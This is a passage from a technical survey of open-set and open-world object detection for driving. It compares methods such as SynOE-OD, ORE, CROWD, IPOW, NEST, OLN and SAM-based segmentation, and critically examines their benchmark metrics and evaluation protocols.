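A full evaluation would also count false "unknown" boxes, but the usual datasets do not allow this. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) explains that annotators have not labelled every object in VOC and COCO, so a box with no matching label may be a false alarm or a correct detection of an unlabelled object. The paper therefore reports recall of unknown objects and adds a test on GraspNet-1billion, which has complete labels.

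A lower error count is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) makes the features of each known class more compact, leaving more space between classes for unknown objects. The method reduces absolute open-set error by 25% to 35% on six benchmarks. We can't tell from that figure how many of the objects no longer mistaken for known classes were labeled "unknown" and how many were not detected at all. *ORDER* reports consistent improvements on the driving datasets BDD and IDD, and the same question applies to its scores on these two measures.

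### Ignoring doubtful background

During training, the proposal network already ignores anchors that moderately overlap a labelled object. This rule could be extended to ignore every negative with an objectness above 0.5. The detector would then not be trained to treat the dog in the example as background, but it would also not be trained to reject shadows that look like cars, and it would continue to draw false boxes on them.

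Detectors are sensitive to changes in their background examples. The paper on online hard example mining found that random sampling without the 1:3 ratio of foreground to background lowered accuracy on known classes by about 3 points, so a detector can't simply do without background examples. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) changes only part of the training. It learns an objectness score from labelled objects alone, so unlabelled objects are not treated as background when that score is learned.

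### Pseudo-labels

Another remedy is to turn unlabelled objects into positive examples. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) builds on the fact that ordinary training images already show many objects that annotators did not label. The training procedure picks unlabelled regions that look like objects and trains the detector to classify them as "unknown". These labels are called pseudo-labels because a model assigns them instead of a person. Joseph and colleagues do this in their open-world detector. Later work on open-world detection also reports unknown recall, the share of labelled unknown objects that a detector finds.

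In the example, the dog's proposals would move from "background" to "unknown" only if something still scores them highly. If the proposal network selects the proposals, the method relies on the part of the detector that has been learning to give the dog a low score. A patch of wall that scores highly also becomes an "unknown" example, and the detector learns to draw boxes on walls.

Pseudo-labels for known classes have a related problem. Liu, Ma and colleagues found in *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* that detectors gain less from extra unlabelled images when those images contain unknown classes. The detector labels some unknown objects as known ones and then trains on these wrong labels.

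*Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2024) reports a proposal network that exceeds a baseline's recall with a fraction of the labelled data. Boxes that contain no object do not lower recall, so this result does not show how many false boxes the network proposes.

### VOS: outliers made of features

VOS ("virtual outlier synthesis", Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies outlier exposure without images of outliers. The second stage of a detector turns each box into a feature vector. VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of each known class, samples vectors from it, and keeps those where its density is low. If a class had a single feature with mean 12 and standard deviation 2, VOS might keep a sample at 5 and discard one at 11. The detector then learns to separate the kept vectors from those of real boxes by their energy, the score that PEBAL uses for pixels.

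The synthetic vectors go straight to the classification part of the detector and have no position in an image, so they do not train the proposals. VOS therefore trains the detector to classify a box around the dog, but not to propose one. *Unknown Sniffer* goes further, arguing that VOS and similar methods protect accuracy on known objects by suppressing unknown objects along with non-objects, which leads to low recall.

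### Outliers painted into street scenes

Ilyas and colleagues, who work at Osnabrück University and the car-parts supplier Aptiv, instead give the detector whole images with labelled unknown objects. Their method, SynOE-OD, prepares the training data in three steps:

1. ChatGPT supplies a list of 90 objects that would be unusual in a street, such as household items and animals.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints a random one into a street photograph, either in place of a known object or on free road.
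3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, checks the result and draws a tight box around the new object.

The third step is necessary because the generator sometimes paints the wrong object, for example another car where it should have painted a penguin. The team prompts Grounding DINO with both names and restores the original photograph if the model labels the object "car". They restored 1,307 cars this way, which raised AP on cars from 51.0 to 54.7. If the generator painted nothing, they discard the box.

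The resulting training set has 10,702 images, with 82,197 labelled known objects and 15,604 outliers. The team adds one class for all unknown objects and fine-tunes an ordinary detector, which learns to find and classify the outliers.

The table compares one version of SynOE-OD with two detectors trained on the same known objects, one of them with VOS. All figures come from Ilyas and colleagues.

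| Training | RoadObstacle21: found (of 557) | False boxes | RoadAnomaly21: found (of 731) | False boxes | Lost and Found: found (of 1,928) | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 142 | 144 | 445 | 6,772 | 553 | 3,932 |
| VOS | 16 | 17 | 291 | 2,359 | 334 | 921 |
| SynOE-OD | 474 | 471 | 419 | 1,222 | 1,245 | 2,565 |

On RoadObstacle21, SynOE-OD finds 85% of the unknown objects, compared with 25% for the detector trained only on known classes and 3% for VOS. VOS finds fewer unknown objects than the known-class detector on all three sets, which fits the criticism that it suppresses them. No official VOS results existed for these benchmarks, so Ilyas and colleagues trained it themselves, and its developers might have obtained better results.

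On RoadAnomaly21, the known-class detector finds slightly more objects than SynOE-OD does. The objects there are often large, and a detector can draw a box around a sheep even if it labels it a pedestrian. Background suppression appears to reduce detection mainly for small obstacles on the road. The 6,772 false boxes overstate the known-class detector's errors, because the evaluation counted all its boxes as unknown objects, probably including those around real cars and people.

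SynOE-OD still draws many false boxes. About half of its boxes are correct on RoadObstacle21, a third on Lost and Found and a quarter on RoadAnomaly21. If the Lost and Found test used all 1,203 frames, SynOE-OD drew about two false boxes per frame there. Braking for each one would make a car undrivable, so the planner would need a stricter threshold or some other check.

On the OoDIS benchmark, three versions of SynOE-OD beat the strongest earlier method, which uses a text-guided detector without further training. The paper's main scores are 57.6 on RoadObstacle21, 29.4 on RoadAnomaly21 and 39.2 on Fishyscapes, compared with 48.5, 22.7 and 22.7 for the earlier method, but they combine the best results of two different detectors. The smallest version, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, beats the earlier method by only 0.3 points on RoadObstacle21 but by 12.6 on Fishyscapes.

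Dream-Box trains only the proposal network on outliers, and its paper argues that a single extra class for everything unknown may not generalise. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by removing the 20 outlier classes that also occur in the test sets. DINO-DETR lost at most 1.5 points of AP. A version built on Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on Lost and Found when they removed those classes and 4.1 when they removed 20 unrelated ones instead. The variety of outliers therefore seems to matter more than whether they match the test objects.

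It is unclear how new the test objects are to the detector. DINO-DETR started from weights trained on COCO, whose labelled classes include dogs, sheep and cows, and Grounding DINO's earlier training covered far more kinds of object. Fine-tuning from the same weights without outliers gave poor results, so the outliers are necessary, but a detector that had never been trained on labelled sheep might benefit less from them.

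SynOE-OD also doesn't remove the original cause, because real objects without labels in the nuImages photographs still count as background, while painted ones count as unknown. A detector could reduce its training loss by learning to recognise painted objects, just as networks trained on pasted objects may learn to recognise pasting. The results on real obstacles show that it learns more than that, but not how much the unlabelled objects still limit its performance.

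The known classes lose little AP on average. With all the outliers, DINO-DETR's AP on nuImages fell from 40.4 to 38.7. With a quarter of them, it fell only to 40.0, and AP on RoadObstacle21 still rose from 12.0 to 46.4. The losses are largest for rare classes whose objects the generator painted over. AP fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, but by only 1.2 for cars. Buses are also rare, but the generator never replaced them, and their AP fell by only 0.7. Painting outliers only on free road might therefore avoid most of the loss on bicycles.

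## ORE and the open-world detection benchmarks: how many unknown objects are found

Ilyas and colleagues gave their detector examples of "unknown" by painting odd objects into street scenes. ORE, the detector Joseph and colleagues published with their definition of open-world detection, instead uses unlabelled objects already in the training photographs. Most later open-world detectors are tested on the same benchmark as ORE. On its first stage, the best published detectors now find about 50% of unknown objects, up from about 5%. Detectors have improved, but part of the rise comes from letting them draw more boxes. Nearly all of these results are on everyday photographs.

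### Eighty classes in four tasks

The benchmark imitates a world in which labels arrive in batches. It divides the 80 COCO classes into four tasks of 20.

| Task | Classes that receive labels | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the Pascal VOC classes, such as person, car, dog and chair | 16,551 |
| 2 | truck, street objects, wild animals, bags, kitchen appliances | 45,520 |
| 3 | sports equipment and food | 39,402 |
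| 4 | electronics, tableware, other household objects | 40,260 |

The detector learns the tasks in order. After Task 1 it has learned 20 classes, and objects from the other 60 count as "unknown". After Task 2 it has learned 40. No unknown classes remain after Task 4, so the measures for unknown objects stop at Task 3.

Training a detector on a new batch of classes tends to make it forget the old ones. When Joseph and colleagues trained a plain Faster R-CNN on Task 2, its mean average precision (mAP, the average AP over classes) on the first 20 classes fell from 56.2 to 4.1. ORE therefore stores at least 50 labelled examples of each class, about 34 MB in all, and trains on them again after each task. This brought its mAP on the old classes to 52.4. Training the plain detector on stored examples in the same way brought it back to 51.1, so most of the recovery comes from the stored examples.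 With 100 examples per class instead of 50, ORE gave 11,065 unknown objects a known label, up from 7,772, and its mAP on the old classes did not improve.

### How ORE marks an object as unknown

ORE adds three parts to Faster R-CNN, one of which creates pseudo-labels. In each training image, ORE labels as "unknown" the one proposal with the highest objectness score among those that do not overlap a labelled object. If a litter bin scores higher than the unlabelled dog in the earlier example, ORE labels the bin, and training can still treat the dog as background.

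Another part, contrastive clustering, arranges the feature vectors that the second stage computes for each box. ORE keeps a prototype for every known class and one for "unknown", each a slowly updated average of recent feature vectors. If *D* is the distance between an object's feature vector and a prototype, the object adds to the loss

- *D* for the prototype of its own class
- max(0, 10 − *D*) for every other prototype

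Suppose a car's vector lies 3 from the car prototype, 8 from the bus prototype and more than 10 from all others. It adds 3 + (10 − 8) = 5 to the loss, so training pulls it towards the car prototype and pushes it away from the bus prototype. This should leave room between the clusters where unfamiliar objects can fall.

The remaining part labels each box at test time using its energy, a score that several pixel methods also use. ORE fits one Weibull distribution to the energies of known objects in a held-out set of images, and another to the energies of unknown objects. It labels a box "unknown" if its energy is more likely under the second distribution.

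Joseph and colleagues tested the parts of ORE on Task 1. The detector in the last row was also trained with labels for the unknown classes. Lower is better for both wilderness impact and the number of unknown objects detected as a known class, the two measures from the previous section.

| Version | Unknown objects given a known class | Wilderness impact | Known-class mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 13,396 | 0.070 | 56.2 |
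| ORE without the energy classifier | 12,064 | 0.056 | 56.4 |
| ORE without clustering | 9,011 | 0.045 | 56.0 |
| ORE | 8,234 | 0.022 | 56.3 |
| With labels for unknown classes | 7,080 | 0.020 | 57.8 |

ORE comes close to the performance of the detector trained with all the labels. It loses about three-quarters of its reduction in errors without the energy classifier, the only part that needs labelled unknown objects.

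ORE's reported failures would matter on a road. It has trouble with crowded scenes and with small unknown objects next to larger known ones, and it labelled a giraffe seen from behind as a horse. After Task 1 it also marked an external hard drive and a Walkman as unknown, but after Task 4 it no longer detected them, although they belong to none of the 80 classes.

### Labels from the validation set

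ORE's held-out images carry labels for every class, including the ones that are supposed to be unknown. Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, object that this breaks the task's rule that a detector learns only from labels of known classes, and they call the resulting gains misleading. *Open World DETR* (2022) also considers it a violation of the task definition. The survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) describes the labels as weak supervision, while *YOLOOC* (2024) describes them as strong supervision.

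*Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* found that ORE keeps training the network on the held-out images as well as fitting two curves to a single number, so information about the unknown classes can enter the detector itself. Fitting the curves alone would make little use of the labels, and developers of driving software also need some odd objects to set a threshold, as Yan and colleagues did with their validation drives.

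That paper tested ORE with the network's weights frozen during this step. The known-class mAP was 54.0, compared with 58.5 for plain Faster R-CNN, and ORE labelled many known objects "unknown". It gave a known class to only 2,909 unknown objects, compared with 15,118 for Faster R-CNN. A detector that readily labels known objects "unknown" will also give few unknown objects a known class, so the low count alone doesn't show that ORE separates the two well.

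The paper also re-implemented ORE for Task 1, with a newer version of Faster R-CNN and longer training, and cited users' reports that they could not reproduce the published results. ORE, still using the labelled held-out images, gave 6,833 unknown objects a known class, 19% fewer than Faster R-CNN's 8,468. In the original experiments the reduction was 39%. The paper's own detector, which used no labels of unknown objects, made 5,781 of these errors. These results come from a competing team, and the two baselines differ, but ORE seems to have looked close to the fully labelled detector mostly because of the original set-up.

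Zhao and colleagues also criticise the test images. Part of the test set comes from Pascal VOC, where correctly finding an unlabelled traffic light counts as an error. The set also contains near-duplicate images. Their replacement uses 4,952 COCO images, after they removed 48 with incomplete labels.

Later papers mostly kept the original benchmark, now called M-OWODB, and added S-OWODB, which uses only COCO images and puts each broad group of classes, such as animals or vehicles, into a single task. In M-OWODB, trucks are unknown while cars and buses are known, and zebras are unknown while horses are known. In S-OWODB, a detector cannot rely on such similar known classes.

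### Unknown recall and its blind spot

Joseph and colleagues reported how many unknown objects ORE misnamed but not how many it found. Later papers therefore report unknown recall:

U-Recall = unknown objects matched by a box labelled "unknown" / all labelled unknown objects

A box matches an object if their IoU is at least 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues split unknown recall into two measures. Unknown detection recall is the share of unknown objects that have a well-placed box with any label. Unknown detection precision is the share of those boxed objects that are labelled "unknown". The invented detector from the previous section labelled 240 of 400 unknown objects "unknown", gave 40 a known class and dropped 120. Its unknown detection recall is therefore 280/400, or 70%, and its unknown detection precision is 240/280, or 86%. Their product is the unknown recall, 60%. The split is useful for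 driving because it separates wrong labels from dropped objects.

Despite its name, unknown detection precision does not measure false alarms. Ordinary precision does, but the incomplete labels of VOC and COCO distort it. Suppose a detector draws ten "unknown" boxes, of which two match labelled objects, five surround unlabelled lamps and shoes, and three contain only bare wall. Measured precision is 20%, while true precision is 70%. For this reason, *Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025) and *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) report only recall.

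The road benchmarks suffer less from this problem, so Ilyas and colleagues could count false boxes on RoadObstacle21.

Recall is easy to inflate when precision is not measured. Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a detector covers the image with a dense grid of boxes, labels them all "unknown", and finds almost every unknown object. Limiting the number of boxes per image prevents this, and most open-world detectors keep 100. The limit affects the measured recall, and papers do not all apply it in the same way.

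### OW-DETR, PROB, CROWD and IPOW

The table shows unknown recall on M-OWODB. In *Knowing the Unknown*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-ran CROWD, Majee and colleagues' detector, with a limit on its boxes. The NEST figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from published comparisons.

| Detector | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE (2021) | 4.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| OW-DETR (2022) | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
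| PROB (2022) | 19.4 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| OrthogonalDet (2024) | 24.6 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| CROWD (2025), as published | 57.9 | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| CROWD, at most 100 unknown boxes | 42.9 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| IPOW (2026), at most 100 unknown boxes | 50.1 | 41.9 | 46.3 |
| NEST (2026), at most 100 boxes in all | 43.5 | 31.0 | 36.4 |

ORE's row probably describes a version without the disputed energy classifier, because the same comparisons list 10,459 unknown objects mislabeled as known classes on Task 1, while ORE's own paper reports 8,234. ORE found only about one unknown object in twenty, which was not evident from the low error counts in the original paper.

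OW-DETR uses object queries, as DETR does, and changes how a detector chooses its "unknown" training examples. From the boxes that match no labelled object, it selects those where the backbone's features respond most strongly. *Open-set object detection* (2024) proposes replacing these responses with ones from DINOv2, the general-purpose vision model that PixOOD also uses. The choice then depends on a model that was trained on many more kinds of object.

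*PROB* (2022) trains without choosing examples of unknown objects. It models the feature vectors of object queries with a Gaussian distribution and uses it to compute an objectness score separate from the class. Recall of unknown objects on Task 1 rose from 7.5% to 19.4%, which is some evidence that the examples earlier methods chose were a poor substitute for labels.

CROWD goes back to choosing examples, but by difference instead of objectness. For each image, it starts from about 500 proposals, discards those with very low objectness, and sets aside up to 30% of the rest as background. It then selects ten that are as unlike the known objects and the background as possible. When Majee and colleagues added only this selection to OrthogonalDet, recall on Task 1 rose from 24.6% to between 50% and 57%, depending on how they measured difference. Adding only their new training loss left it near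 25%.

However, CROWD's published figures are not comparable with earlier ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, its public code keeps every box above a score threshold, up to 10,000 per image. When CROWD was limited to 100 unknown boxes, its recall fell by 15 points on Task 1 and by half on Task 3. It still beats OrthogonalDet on all three tasks with this limit, so the selection helps, but by much less than the reported factor of 2.4.

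IPOW, a detector by Lv and colleagues, describes objects by their attributes. A large language model lists attributes that known classes share, such as having four legs or wheels. CLIP's text encoder turns these into vectors, which the detector learns to recognise in image regions. A region that strongly shows a shared attribute may contain an object even if it fits no known class. A second score measures how poorly background patterns account for the region. On Task 1, the shared attributes raised recall from 23.3% to 45.4%, and adding the background score raised it to 50.4%.

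IPOW also uses these attributes to correct wrong labels. It multiplies the score for a known class by the geometric mean of that class's attribute scores, raised to a power that controls how strong the correction is. Suppose a horse gets a score of 0.8 for "cat" and scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three cat attributes. With a power of 1, its cat score falls to 0.44, while a real cat that also starts at 0.8 but scores 0.9 on every attribute ends up at 0.72. This step cut the number of misnamed unknown objects on Task 1 from 6,264 to 3,648 and lowered recall by 0.3 points.

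Lv and colleagues criticise detectors built on large image-and-text datasets because such models have in effect already seen the unknown classes. Their own detector, IPOW, also depends on CLIP and a language model, though it queries them only about known classes. Its lead over the others may therefore come partly from what those models learned from other data. This would hardly be a fault in a car, but it makes the comparison with detectors that start from ImageNet features less fair.

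*YOLOOC* raises a different objection, that unknown classes appear unlabelled in the training photographs, whereas real unknown objects may never have appeared in training at all. Methods that choose "unknown" examples from training images benefit from this. A detector trained on photographs full of unlabelled suitcases has an advantage in finding suitcases, but not in finding a mattress on a motorway if its training photographs contained no mattresses. *YOLOOC* builds a benchmark in which new classes appear only at test time.

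### NEST and the hundred-box limit

To find where a detector loses unknown objects, Zhang and colleagues traced all 15,704 unknown objects in the Task 1 test of M-OWODB through three successive designs of the detector.

1. With outputs for known classes only, the detector placed a box on 67.3% of the unknown objects and gave every one of them a known class. It called 66% of the trucks cars.
2. With an added output for "not known", nearly all of these objects received the right label. But the detector kept only 100 boxes per image, and 61.1% of the unknown objects had boxes that missed the cut. It found 0.5%.
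3. With a new way to choose the 100 boxes, it found 43.5%.

The second design fails because "not known" covers background as well as unknown objects. The detector gives a patch of wall a higher "not known" probability than a zebra, since a zebra resembles a horse. The median probability was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, so background filled the list. Reversing the order of the list, without retraining, raised recall to 37.6%.

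NEST trains a ranker to predict how well a box fits an object, whatever its class. The training target is the box's IoU with the nearest labelled object, and the loss includes only boxes whose IoU exceeds 0.3. A box around the unlabelled dog has an IoU of 0 with every car, so it is excluded from the loss and the ranker never learns to give it a low score. This removes one source of the background problem in Faster R-CNN, which uses the dog as a negative example. Object Localization Network, covered in the next section, also learns how well boxes fit instead of which class they contain.

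Zhang and colleagues also chose their settings without labels for unknown classes. They hid five of the 20 known classes, trained on the other 15, and treated the hidden ones as unknown on held-out images. ORE could have set its energy curves the same way.

NEST's gains in recall vary widely. On S-OWODB Task 2, NEST has 29.8% and the best earlier detector, an extension of PROB, has 28.7%. On R-OWODB Task 1, NEST has 42.5% and OrthogonalDet has 14.4%. The NEST team built R-OWODB by assigning the COCO classes to tasks at random, and compared NEST there with only two other detectors, both of which it trained itself. On S-OWODB, it compared NEST with the published scores of seven detectors. The large gain on R-OWODB therefore partly reflects weaker baselines.

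It also reflects that NEST gives more of its 100 boxes to unknown objects than the other detectors do. To measure this, only NEST's highest-ranked unknown boxes were kept, as many as OrthogonalDet had drawn.

| R-OWODB | Unknown boxes per image, OrthogonalDet | Recall, OrthogonalDet | Recall, NEST with the same number | Recall, NEST in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 12.1 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 42.5 |
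| Task 2 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 21.0 | 33.1 |
| Task 3 | 53.1 | 22.8 | 37.2 | 40.9 |

On Task 1, the gain falls from 28.1 points to 6.3 when both methods draw the same number of unknown boxes, so more than three-quarters of it comes from drawing more of them. On Task 3, where OrthogonalDet already uses half its boxes for unknown objects, four-fifths of the gain remains. NEST does rank boxes better, with 1.4 to 1.6 times the recall, but the near-tripling in the headline figure comes mostly from using more of the allowed boxes for unknown objects.

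The extra boxes do little harm to scores on these benchmarks. Known-class mAP on R-OWODB Task 1 was 52.6, compared with 53.9 for OrthogonalDet. In a car, though, they would cause false alarms. If an image held five labelled unknown objects, NEST would find about one of them with 12 unknown boxes. The other 11 boxes would be duplicates, unlabelled objects or empty background, and the labels don't show how many of each. A car's software need not keep exactly 100 boxes per image, but it needs some limit, and boxes beyond the first 12 are of little use to a planner that brakes for each one.

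NEST also tries to assign each unknown object to a broad group, such as "animal" or "vehicle". It represents each group as a region of feature space around the known members, with some room for members it has not seen. On R-OWODB Task 3, it assigned 49.5% of the unknown objects it found to the right group, and 26.7% of all unknown objects were both found and correctly grouped. Zhang and colleagues argue that a planner could then expect an unfamiliar zebra to move and a fallen tree to stay still. Relying on these groups would be risky when about half the assignments are wrong, although some errors, such as calling a bus an accessory, would be easier to catch than others.

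### From everyday photographs to roads

M-OWODB, S-OWODB and R-OWODB all consist of VOC and COCO photographs, in which someone usually pointed the camera at the objects. An obstacle on a road is often small, far away and off-centre. Lv and colleagues' tests on DIOR, a dataset of aerial and satellite images, give one indication of how much the kind of image matters. On Task 1, recall fell from 21.8% on everyday photographs to 2.8% on DIOR for their base detector, and from 50.1% to 19.9% for IPOW. The classes differ as well, so the change of viewpoint does not explain the whole drop.

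CODA, a dataset that Kaican Li, Kai Chen and colleagues published in 2022, tests detectors on 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of no more than 12.8%. This measure averages recall over several overlap requirements, most stricter than an IoU of 0.5, so it would be lower than unknown recall for the same boxes. The team also tried an open-world detector, which did not reliably identify the new objects either.

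The road tests of Ilyas and colleagues are more recent and more encouraging. Their detector found 85% of the obstacles on RoadObstacle21, a far higher share than any in the table for M-OWODB, but the tasks are different. On RoadObstacle21 a detector has to find obstacles on a mostly empty road surface, whereas on M-OWODB it has to find every fork, book and handbag in a cluttered room. Unknown recall on COCO, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to recall in driving scenes. The papers on CROWD, IPOW and NEST do not report the driving tests needed to compare their detectors on the road.

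## Object Localization Network: finding objects without naming them

Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, trained Object Localization Network (OLN) to predict only how well a box fits an object. Unlike open-world detectors, OLN does not label each box as a known object, an unknown object or background. It finds both cars and crates but does not identify which are unknown. A car would need a second component to separate known objects from unknown ones, or a planner that avoids everything in its lane.

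### Centreness and overlap instead of a classifier

OLN keeps the two stages of Faster R-CNN but replaces the classifier in each with a measure of fit. The first stage predicts centreness, which is high when a position lies near the middle of an object. If *l*, *r*, *t* and *b* are the distances from the position to the left, right, top and bottom edges of a labelled box, then

centreness = √( min(*l*, *r*)/max(*l*, *r*) × min(*t*, *b*)/max(*t*, *b*) )

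The centre of a car's box scores 1. If the box is 200 pixels wide, a point halfway up and 50 pixels from the left edge scores √(50/150), or about 0.58.

The second stage takes the boxes with the highest predicted centreness, adjusts them and predicts each one's IoU with the object. The final score is the square root of centreness times IoU, so a box with a predicted centreness of 0.9 and a predicted IoU of 0.8 scores 0.85.

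OLN differs most from Faster R-CNN in how it chooses training examples. It samples 256 anchors at random from those with an IoU above 0.3 with a labelled box, and uses no background anchors. If an unlabelled dog is away from the labelled cars, a box around it therefore never enters the loss, as with NEST's ranker.

OLN never trains on empty sky, yet it doesn't cover the sky with high-scoring boxes. It seems to learn enough about poor fits from badly placed boxes around cars. When Kim and colleagues added one background anchor to every 256, recall changed by only 0.1 points.

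The rule does not protect every unlabelled object. Suppose a large dog stands in front of a car, and a box that fits the dog perfectly has an IoU of 0.4 with the car. That box passes the threshold, and OLN learns to give it a score of 0.4. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* makes a related objection, that the method only partly solves the problem because it still needs a carefully set overlap threshold.

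### Recall on sixty unseen classes

Kim and colleagues trained on COCO photographs using labels for only the 20 Pascal VOC classes, the same 20 as in Task 1 of ORE's benchmark, and measured recall on the other 60 classes. They report recall averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Boxes on objects from the 20 labelled classes do not count towards the limit on the number of boxes.

| Method | Recall with 10 boxes | 100 boxes | 1,000 boxes |
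|---|---|---|---|
| MCG, which uses hand-designed cues and no learning | 10.4 | 24.9 | 43.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, one "object" class | 11.7 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, unseen objects kept out of the background | 13.3 | 28.7 | 44.3 |
| Cascade RPN | 12.6 | 27.7 | 46.4 |
| OLN | 17.7 | 32.7 | 45.1 |

OLN's advantage is in ranking boxes. With ten boxes, its recall is 1.5 times that of Faster R-CNN, but with a thousand boxes, its recall is slightly lower than Cascade RPN's.

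The third row shows the effect of the background labels. For this version, Kim and colleagues used the hidden labels to keep the 60 unseen classes out of the background examples. With 100 boxes, this recovered 3.2 of the 7.2 points between Faster R-CNN and OLN. Background labels may account for more of the gap, because objects outside COCO's 80 classes still counted as background, but the classifier itself appears to cause much of the loss. Adding an object-or-background classifier to OLN's second stage lowered its recall from 32.7 to 27.3. Kim and colleagues explain that such a classifier learns the union of the 20 training classes instead of a general idea of an object.

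Reducing only the share of background in training does not help a classifier. When background made up one in 256 of Faster R-CNN's training anchors instead of half, recall fell from 25.5 to 21.8.

False boxes can't be counted on COCO because its labels are incomplete, so the team labelled every object in 109 frames from RoboNet, a collection of videos in which robot arms handle cluttered bins. After training on COCO, OLN had an AP of 24.6 on these frames, compared with 10.7 for Faster R-CNN. A version of OLN that also predicts masks had 26.4. None of these tests uses a driving dataset, although the paper gives an obstacle on the road as an example of something people notice without knowing its name.

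On RoboNet, OLN mistakenly drew separate boxes around the handle and the head of a cleaning brush. *Open world Instance Segmentation* (Kalluri, 2024) addresses such errors by merging rough segments of object parts into whole objects, and reports significant gains over OLN. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* argues that OLN remains biased because it still learns only from the labelled classes. For example, a network that has learned what a well-framed car looks like may give a low score to a chain across a driveway.

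### Objectness for every pixel

Noguchi, Ohgushi and Yamanaka (2024), in *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores*, brought objectness to road segmentation. Their network, developed at Toyota, makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each known class and one more for "object", which merges the foreground classes such as cars and traffic signals. A car pixel trains both "car" and "object", and a road pixel trains only "road". With *p*ₖ as the probability of known class *k*, the anomaly score is

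*S* = *p*_object × Π (1 − *p*ₖ)

The product is high where no known class fits, but the first factor lowers it where nothing looks like an object. The table applies the formula to four made-up pixels.

| Pixel | Known classes | Product | *p*_object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a car | car 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Unclear patch of a facade | building 0.3, wall 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
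| Crate | road 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Crate with low objectness | road 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Noguchi and colleagues compared the product alone with the full score, using the same network and no unknown objects in training.

| Test set | AP, product alone | AP, with objectness | FPR95, product alone | FPR95, with objectness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 34.0 | 81.5 | 29.5 | 3.9 |
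| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 32.2 | 25.9 | 43.9 | 27.9 |
| RoadAnomaly | 23.3 | 48.4 | 72.7 | 44.2 |

The team attributes the gains to fewer false alarms in the background. But the largest gain was on Lost and Found, where the evaluation covers only the road and the obstacles on it, so objectness must be removing false alarms on the road surface there. AP fell on the Fishyscapes images because some obstacles received low objectness, like the last crate in the invented example.

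Training on Cityscapes' void regions as substitutes for unknown objects, as SynBoost does, raised AP on the Fishyscapes images to 49.0. Because the network is often unsure about rare classes, merging the 19 known classes into seven broad ones then raised AP to 66.1 and cut FPR95 from 24.6% to 9.9%. The full method with 19 classes takes 15.6 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card and lowers mIoU by about one point.

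This objectness score comes from a classifier, which OLN avoids using. Classification does less harm here because Cityscapes labels nearly every pixel, so few unlabelled objects are treated as negatives. The classifier may still learn mainly what the listed classes look like, and the team names more universal object concepts as the main direction for future work.

### Prompting Segment Anything

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), the predecessor of SAM 2, outlines whatever a user marks with a point or a box. It doesn't identify which objects are unusual, so several groups use an anomaly score to choose where to apply it. This should turn ragged patches of high-scoring pixels into outlines of whole objects.

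Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, call their version S2M. It has three steps:

1. An existing method computes an anomaly score for every pixel.
2. A Faster R-CNN takes this score map, not the photograph, and draws boxes around likely objects. It learned to do this from street scenes with pasted COCO objects.
3. SAM receives the photograph and the boxes and outlines the object in each box. S2M combines all the outlines into one mask.

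S2M needs no threshold for its final mask. The team compared its IoU with that of RPL, the pixel method that supplies S2M's scores, using RPL's best threshold for each dataset. S2M raised IoU from 28.7 to 67.6 on the validation images of RoadObstacle21, from 15.8 to 30.5 on the Fishyscapes obstacles, and from 51.0 to 58.5 on RoadAnomaly.

The much larger gains in mean F1 are misleading. The S2M team reports 5.7 for RPL and 65.0 for S2M on the same RoadObstacle21 images, but *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports 56.7 for RPL under the benchmark's own protocol. The S2M team averages F1 over all score thresholds, so a method that works well only within a narrow band of thresholds scores close to zero. Such a method is harder to deploy, but its masks are not necessarily poor.

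S2M also cannot recover an object that the score map misses. In its reported failures, the objects were tiny and translucent, and RPL's best possible IoU on those images was 0.03% or less. S2M takes 276 milliseconds per image, compared with 217 for RPL alone.

*UGainS* (2023) prompts SAM with points instead of boxes, sampling the points from high-scoring regions. It keeps one mask per object, which is more useful than a combined mask for following a moving object. Zhao and colleagues found that points gave less accurate outlines than boxes, because a single noisy pixel can put a point in the wrong place.

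Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned SAM instead of only prompting it. They fed RbA's anomaly scores into SAM's features and multiplied the scores by a road mask to make a prompt. They argue that earlier methods flag roadside vegetation and distant buildings, which don't matter for driving. On RoadAnomaly, AP rose from RbA's 85.4 to 92.5. Under the benchmark's protocol, mean F1 rose from 46.8 to 61.5 on RoadAnomaly21 and from about 60 to 69.6 on RoadObstacle21.

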